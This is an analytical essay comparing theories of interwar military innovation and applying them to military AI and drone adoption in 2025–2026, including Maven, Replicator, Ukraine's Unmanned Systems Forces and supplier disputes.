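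Each main chapter compares how several countries handled one military problem. One covers British, French and German armour, another covers American, British and Japanese carriers, and others cover amphibious landings, strategic bombing, close air support, submarines and radar. The countries had similar technology, so technology cannot explain most of the differences in outcome. Countries that handled a problem badly get as much attention as those that handled it well. In the closing chapter, *Military innovation in peacetime*, Barry Watts and Murray ask how long it took to turn a vague vision into a capability that worked in combat, and whether individuals or groups mattered more.

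Murray, whose lectures draw on this research, concludes that education, experiment and leadership mattered most, while technology and money only made change possible. The US Navy had little to spend for most of the period, but its work at Newport and on Langley was cheap. Lack of money still limited what the navy could do. War games showed as early as 1921 that a fleet crossing the Pacific would need to resupply at sea, but for most of the next two decades the navy could not afford to work out how.

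Good experiments had to be able to show that the people who ran them were wrong. In wargames at the US Naval War College in Newport, players tested ideas until the ideas failed. In France, by contrast, General Maurice Gamelin ordered in 1936 that officers get the high command's approval before publishing any article or book. One French officer later recalled "a profound silence" until the defeat of 1940.

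Murray also finds that forces innovated more coherently when they had a specific opponent in mind. The US Navy planned against Japan and had to think about distance, fuel and bases. The German army planned against France, Poland and Czechoslovakia, which outnumbered it, and became interested in mobility as a substitute for strength. Rosen finds that American innovators had poor intelligence about Japan and worked from broad changes in their situation. This is compatible with Murray's finding, because American officers knew whom they might fight and across which ocean, even though they knew little about the Japanese navy's plans and equipment.

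Few armed forces studied the First World War honestly, and Murray counts only two major efforts after 1918. In Germany, General Hans von Seeckt set up 57 committees and asked them what new situations the war had produced, how well prewar ideas had worked, and which problems still had no solution. When the peace treaty forced him to shrink the officer corps, he favoured men from the General Staff, who valued study, over other groups, including decorated combat veterans. In 1932 two of the army's leading generals personally rewrote its main doctrinal manual.

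General John Pershing's American headquarters made the other study, and the US Army turned it into sound field regulations in the early 1920s. The army was about as large as Germany's and might have developed similarly, but it promoted officers by seniority, which gave able men no advantage over incompetent ones. George Marshall made the infantry school at Fort Benning, Georgia, an exception. Fifty future generals taught there under him and another 150 attended as students, but Marshall could not promote them.

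The contrast supports Rosen's emphasis on careers, but the two armies differed in more than promotions. American troops were scattered in small garrisons across a continent, and the army held no large manoeuvres until war had begun in Europe. Germany also had hostile neighbours and a recent defeat to explain. Although the German army examined its tactics ruthlessly, it ignored its strategic mistakes and, by Murray's account, then repeated nearly all of them.

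### When innovation does harm

American bomber doctrine shows that a service can do much of what Rosen describes and still misjudge the next war. Officers at the Air Corps Tactical School developed a theory of victory in which bombers would fly high in daylight and destroy the few factories on which the rest of the enemy's economy depended. The school was prestigious, and several future air force leaders taught there.

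But the airmen had no specific enemy in mind. They used the American economy as their model for an enemy's, although the German economy had different weak points. They also assumed that no serious air defence would stop the bombers. Peacetime exercises could not show whether they were right. The Battle of Britain in 1940 was a warning about unescorted bombers, but American airmen dismissed it as irrelevant to them.

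In August and October 1943, American bombers attacked Schweinfurt, a centre of German ball-bearing production. The Americans lost 60 B-17s in each raid, each with a crew of about ten men. The analysts who picked the target had overestimated how much losing ball bearings would hurt Germany. Fighters with extra fuel tanks later provided the escort the bombers needed. Rosen attributes part of that success to luck, because the Germans moved their fighters in a way that helped the Americans.

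Murray judges that the doctrine played a significant part in destroying the German war economy once commanders adapted it. The harm came from treating an untested theory as settled, because crews died before commanders corrected it.

Rosen looked for bad innovations in the American armed forces and reported no clear case. He thought the services' mistakes came from failing to innovate. Kendrick Kuo disagrees, and argues in the dissertation *Military Magic* (2022) that innovation is most likely to do harm when a service's commitments grow while its resources shrink. Leaders then fear that they cannot do their job, so they are strongly drawn to a radical new method that promises to do more with less. They interpret thin evidence generously, rush testing and cut older methods to pay for the new one.

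Kuo's main case is British armour. Within two years of the armistice the army shrank from 3.5 million men to 350,000, while the empire grew to cover a quarter of the world's land. The army's budget fell by another quarter between 1922 and 1926. J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart, the best-known advocates of the tank, argued that fast tanks could solve this problem by doing most of the work of infantry, artillery and cavalry, and that one remodelled division would be worth at least four existing ones. Experimental units in 1927 and 1928 failed to reach their exercise objectives, and critics pointed to anti-tank guns and mechanical breakdowns. The army still built armoured brigades made up almost entirely of tanks.

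In North Africa in 1941 and 1942, the British began almost every battle with more infantry, tanks and artillery than their opponents, and much of the fighting took place on open desert that should have suited their ideas. But they performed poorly until they went back to using tanks, infantry and guns together.

This reverses a familiar story in which conservative British generals rejected the tank while the Germans embraced it. Kuo names Murray among the scholars who tell it. Yet some of Murray's own evidence fits Kuo's version. Armoured divisions made up less than a tenth of the German army in 1940, and they succeeded because they worked closely with ordinary infantry and artillery. On this reading, Britain went wrong by discarding too much, and the Germans did well partly because they kept most of their existing forces.

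Kuo's explanation of why the British gambled is less secure than his account of what went wrong. German commanders and anti-tank guns also contributed to British defeats. It can also be hard to tell which services faced the dangerous combination. Kuo places Germany in a milder category, although the peace treaty had left it with a tiny army among stronger neighbours. The US Navy of the 1920s had little money and an ocean to cross, but it kept its battleships while it tested carriers. This exception does not refute Kuo, who claims only that the combination makes harm more likely, but it suggests that leaders under pressure can still choose to hedge.

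### Choosing cases after the result is known

Aircraft carriers are a popular example because the outcome is well known. *Incubate Innovation* (Mayer, 2019) offers their development between the wars as a guide for today's US Navy. Murray himself warns against working backwards from a famous battle, because the historian can easily pick out the decisions that led to victory and leave out the arguments, accidents and abandoned alternatives. It is also easier to judge an experiment "honest" when its result proved correct.

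Officers in a dispute over reform don't have hindsight. *Evolving towards military innovation*, an article on the Australian Army, points out that without it the dispute looks less like reactionaries defending their interests and more like a principled debate between professionals. The admirals who doubted carriers in 1925 were judging fragile aircraft with short ranges, and some of their doubts were reasonable.

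Innovation may also have been unusually easy between the wars. Combined-arms tactics, submarine warfare, strategic bombing and even carrier warfare had all appeared in some form by November 1918, so officers were often developing something they had already glimpsed. Murray suspects that the decades before 1914 are a better guide to the present. Industry was then transforming whole societies, and nobody could see what this meant for war.

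Moffett's record looks different depending on which projects a historian follows. His bureau put aircraft on carriers, battleships and cruisers, but also on submarines and rigid airships. He backed all of these projects with the same powers and political friends. He died in 1933 in the crash of the navy airship Akron. A study that covered all the bureau's projects, and followed the airships as closely as the carriers, would give a fairer idea of how often the bureau's methods worked.

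## What do these theories explain about the adoption of military AI?

Posen and Rosen mostly studied change built around a particular machine, such as the tank or the aircraft carrier. AI is harder to fit into their theories because similar software can sort photographs, steer a drone or plan a supply convoy. Two theories of how technology spreads between states address this range of uses more directly, but they disagree about which states will gain.

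Michael Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity concerns a state's ability to meet the financial and organisational demands of an innovation. Financial demands are high when the hardware is expensive and has no civilian use, as with stealth aircraft. Organisational demands are high when a change alters what a service sees as its main task or lowers the standing of its leading officers. An innovation that is cheap and requires little organisational change should spread quickly, so being first brings little lasting advantage. A costly and disruptive one spreads slowly, and leading powers may fail to adopt it because they have the most invested in the old way of fighting.

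Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applied the theory to AI. He argued that if military AI stays close to commercial AI, many countries will acquire it and the gap between the United States and its rivals may narrow. If instead the best military uses come from defence research, or computing costs exclude most countries, the richest states will pull ahead. In either case, Horowitz expected armed forces to adopt AI easily where it helped people do their existing jobs, and to struggle where it changed which careers led to high command.

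*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) bases its predictions on the history of electricity. It calls electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and brings its full benefits only when other things change around it. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

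Armed forces were also slow to adopt new technology. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Even Bradley Fiske, who led much of the navy's work on electricity, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Other writers predicted electric death rays, but most of the advances were in communications.

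Ding and Dafoe also compare Britain with Russia, whose military paid for electrical research and jammed Japanese radio in 1904. But Russia's electrical industry was weak, and by 1914 its forces were far behind Britain's in communications. Russia came much closer to keeping up in submarines, which required a narrower set of skills. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a wide base of civilian engineers, and that star researchers matter less. They expect AI to change war through many improvements in areas such as logistics, intelligence and communications. If AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s.

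The submarine comparison is a good way to separate the effect of electricity from that of Russia's general backwardness, but it is a single case, and Russian submarines also depended on German engines. The date is much less well supported, because it assumes that AI will take as long as electricity did, and Ding and Dafoe cite some evidence that adoption has been speeding up.

The two theories conflict partly because they measure adoption differently. Horowitz's first scenario is about how quickly countries acquire AI. Ding and Dafoe reply that adoption depends on how widely an army uses a technology, so an army with one dynamo has not adopted electricity.

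### Orders from the top

Posen's theory would explain the adoption of military AI by pressure from politicians. In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026 from the Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2026), US defense secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He described military AI as a race. He ordered seven projects to hold their first demonstrations within six months, and wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A Barrier Removal Board, meeting monthly, could waive any requirement not set by law. Exercises that made no serious use of AI could lose funding.

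This is unusually direct civilian intervention, and Hegseth justified it by foreign competition, as Posen would expect. The early results are poor. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the demonstrations and had not commented on the projects' status. A few months is too short to judge a change in doctrine, but the delay suggests that orders alone were not enough.

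The memo also leaves much of the work to the services. Each service chief chooses the officer who will fit AI into that service's ideas about how to fight. In Posen's account, politicians rely on mavericks, and a chief who dislikes the strategy is unlikely to appoint one. Hegseth ordered special hiring and pay for technical staff, but the published memo has no instructions on promotion, which Rosen would consider most important.

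An earlier programme shows more clearly how the services can shape a project started by civilian officials. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, launched Replicator, which was meant to deliver several thousand expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. According to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), it had delivered only hundreds by its deadline in August 2025. Most were Switchblades, small drones that fly into a target and explode. They cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

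Hicks had given Replicator no budget of its own, hoping to move faster by avoiding a new bureaucracy. But because the money came through the services, the existing bureaucracy kept control. The services could require the Replicator team to use existing types of contract, and a committee of the services chose the aircraft. Two offices then managed the purchase of the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and one for its munition. Units received the new drones without new doctrine for using them.

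A committee on which every service has a seat is the opposite of Arleigh Burke's approach to Polaris, which was to go around the navy's bureaus. Such a committee also gives the services little reason to outdo one another, so it loses the benefit that supporters of interservice rivalry hope for.

Steckler bases this explanation on interviews with two officials who worked on Replicator, and they have a reason to blame procedure for the programme's disappointing results. He also blames weak American manufacturing, which a separate budget would not have fixed. The Pentagon can also sometimes buy quickly. SpektreWorks, a small company, won a contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, and US forces were using it in combat less than a year later.

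The Pentagon's later Drone Dominance programme chooses drones through competitions. A Ukrainian producer working with a British company won the first round, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that after the second round, in September 2026, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones. Replicator's plan also looked impressive, so this plan alone doesn't show that the Pentagon will adopt drones on that scale.

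Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. In December 2026 an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A separate command could give drones and other autonomous systems senior officers to argue for them, which Replicator lacked. Whether those officers will have good careers is still unknown.

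### Helicopter pilots and their drones

The US Army's attempt to pair Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones is a better test of Rosen's theory because it lasted more than a decade. Steckler served in the programme as an army aviation officer.

The idea had already worked in Iraq in 2006, when a unit called Task Force ODIN combined drones with Apache helicopters and kept changing its equipment and methods. The commander of the aviation brigade involved said that missions succeeded 80 per cent of the time when the aircraft worked alone and up to 95 per cent when they worked together.

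In 2014 the army began putting Apache helicopters and Shadow drones under one command, mainly to replace a scout helicopter it was retiring. The drones were meant to find targets for the helicopter pilots. One officer said the aim was to give Shadow operators a "gun pilot mentality". But the Shadow worked poorly with the Apache. It took a long time to launch and could not fly in some of the wind and rain that an Apache could handle, and Apache crews were too busy to deal with the drone's technical problems. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. The army kept the programme until 2025.

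Branch loyalty clearly played a part. In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the army's aviation centre, opposed investing in more drones, saying "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." Drone operators were enlisted soldiers, with lower pay and education requirements than helicopter pilots, so they had no obvious route to the top of the branch. Steckler adds that soldiers in an army programme for training AI specialists have done worse in promotions than the army as a whole.

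Rosen would expect drones to do badly under these conditions. But the Shadow was unreliable, which would also explain why pilots ignored it. Infantry brigades had valued the same drone for reconnaissance, a more limited job that suited it. We therefore cannot tell from this case how a good drone would have fared in the same branch.

Career incentives explain more convincingly why the army persisted. Officers benefited from continuing the programme and reporting success, and junior leaders had few ways to report that the pairing did not work. The army named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the programme. His criticism is more credible because it undercuts an honour he shared. Rosen recommends rewarding officers who practise a new way of fighting so that it will last, but here the rewards helped to preserve a bad one.

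### Maven and the difference between speed and change

The armed forces adopted Maven much more easily. It began in 2017 as a project to search drone video with image-recognition software, and grew into the Maven Smart System, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that image recognition raised the number of targets processed each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000. Adding Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, raised it to 5,000.

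This fits adoption capacity theory well. Horowitz argued in 2018 that Maven would be relatively easy to adopt because software that examines drone footage threatens no high-status military career. He contrasted it with the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. The X-47B might have disrupted naval aviation, and the US military did not fund its production.

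The US military adopted Maven quickly, but that does not make it an innovation. US forces used it in the 2026 war with Iran, and Steckler concludes that faster targeting neither brought strategic success nor changed how the United States fights. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven could reportedly process 5,000 a day, so the supply of targets was probably no longer the main limit on the campaign.

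A fiftyfold increase could itself count as a change in how a force fights. The pace of the first day was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Whether such an increase is adaptation or innovation depends on where one draws the line between them, which the field has never settled. One useful test, from Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo's *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare* (2023), is whether armed forces start to build new command arrangements and entirely new formations. By Steckler's account of the war, Maven has mainly sped up work that people were already doing.

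A count of targets also leaves out mistakes. Steckler reports that an airstrike on a school in Minab killed more than 175 children and teachers and was under formal investigation in August 2026. He compares the target figures to counts of sorties and bombs in Vietnam, which were notoriously poor measures of success. Rosen's account of wartime learning points to the same danger, since a force that uses the wrong measure can keep improving on it without getting closer to winning.

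Staffing for oversight has not kept up with the Pentagon's adoption of AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the Pentagon's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. It describes problems with staffing and with coordination between parts of the department. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office in charge had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. By then the department had reported 378 uses of AI.

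The audit is about oversight, but it is also relevant to adoption because the Pentagon created the programme partly to persuade people to use AI. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthi movement in Yemen, the captain of a US warship delayed installing an AI-based software update because of doubts about using it in combat. Without doctrine, training or convincing tests, the delay may have been the right decision, even though it may look like resistance to innovation.

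In his memo, Hegseth accepts that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". In May 2025 the Pentagon had also ordered its weapons-testing office to cut its staff by nearly 74 per cent, and GAO warned in a separate report that continued shortages would make it hard to oversee tests effectively. In his work on harmful innovation, Kuo treats rushed testing as a danger sign, but he expects it when resources are shrinking. American defence spending in 2026 was the highest on record, so political pressure for speed may produce the same behaviour without a shortage of money.

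### Ukraine's drone forces

Ukraine offers the strongest challenge to Rosen's view that major innovation takes about a generation. Mykyta Zhuiko, a Ukrainian colonel, makes this case in *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). At the start of the full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukrainian units used commercial drones to make up for Russia's larger numbers. Small units and volunteers tested tactics, and the successful ones attracted money and official support. In February 2024, Ukraine created the Unmanned Systems Forces as a separate branch of its armed forces.

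Zhuiko argues that this was an innovation by Rosen's standards, because it changed doctrine, organisation and force structure within about two years. He thinks Rosen correctly described armies that depended on slow, centralised research, but that commercial technology and constant combat feedback have removed those limits.

Ukraine has adopted drones quickly, and some of the pressure to do so came from below, which Grissom thought the older schools neglected. Steckler reports that senior Ukrainian leaders resisted small piloted drones because they seemed low-tech, until demand from the front overcame their doubts. Ukraine also cut the time it takes to test and approve an unmanned system from between one and two years to as little as two weeks. Soldiers can stop using a cheap drone if it fails.

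But Zhuiko makes Rosen's position sound stricter than it is. Rosen accepted that armed forces can innovate in wartime, but found that they usually do so late. Ukraine had been fighting since 2014, so its new branch appeared ten years into the conflict and two years into the full-scale war.

In Rosen's account, innovation takes a generation mainly because young officers need that long to reach high command. A new branch can quickly open a path to promotion, but it will take years to see whether officers who built their careers on drones rise to lead the armed forces as a whole. Ukraine's experience shows that a force can reorganise much faster than Rosen's cases suggest, but it is too early to tell whether the change will outlast the war.

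The Ukrainian case is also weaker evidence about AI than about drones. Most of Ukraine's drones still depend on a human pilot, and the country trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Some drones can keep flying towards a chosen target after losing contact with the pilot. According to a 2025 study that Steckler cites, AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. This is a large gain, but in a job that pilots were already doing. The reorganisation came from using cheap drones in huge numbers, and most of it would have made sense with very little AI.

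Other countries may not be able to match Ukraine's speed. Ukraine was fighting for survival and could buy cheap Chinese parts. The United States restricts Chinese components in its weapons, and its wars are usually far from home.

### When the supplier can refuse

The older theories are mostly about politicians, officers and military services. They explain little about a company that makes an important military technology, sells it mainly to civilians and has its own views on how armed forces should use it.

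This has already affected Maven. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on the project, and Google did not renew its contract. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the use of AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic wanted to enforce limits on how the Pentagon used Claude, while Hegseth had called in a January memo for models without such restrictions and contracts that allowed "any lawful use". Kane and Chaudhry recount that on 1 May, after the dispute, the Pentagon increased the number of companies whose advanced models it allowed on its most secret networks from one to eight. Steckler reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also faced criticism and resignations after they signed Pentagon contracts without the guardrails Anthropic had demanded.

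Neither dispute stopped the military from using AI. Maven kept growing after Google left, and the Pentagon found other suppliers in 2026. One company's refusal matters less when several others sell something similar. But the armed forces depend on suppliers after the sale, because commercial models keep changing. Hegseth's 30-day rule increases this dependence, since each new version comes from a company and must be tested again.

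Ding and Dafoe come closest to explaining this, because they expect armed forces to rely on civilian industry for a general-purpose technology. But they treat industry mainly as a source of skills and equipment, and say little about whether companies and their employees want to help. Horowitz noted in 2018 that some AI firms, including DeepMind, refused to work with armed forces. He still measures a state's capacity by its money and organisation, but a state could have plenty of both and fail to get a particular company's consent.

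The problem is wider for NATO, many of whose members are small. For *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, Herzog and Kunertova (2024) interviewed senior officials in Brussels, who were worried about access to companies with the right talent. Traditional arms manufacturers build tanks and jets well but struggle to attract programmers, and many young engineers do not want military work. In October 2022 a group of robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, pledged not to weaponise their products, which prompted NATO officials to think about the alliance's reputation with private firms.

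These interviews are better evidence of what worried officials than of how much AI their countries adopted, but they also suggest a limit on civilian intervention. The United States spends several times as much on emerging technology as all of Europe, so a European minister who overcomes the generals' objections may still need an American company's agreement.
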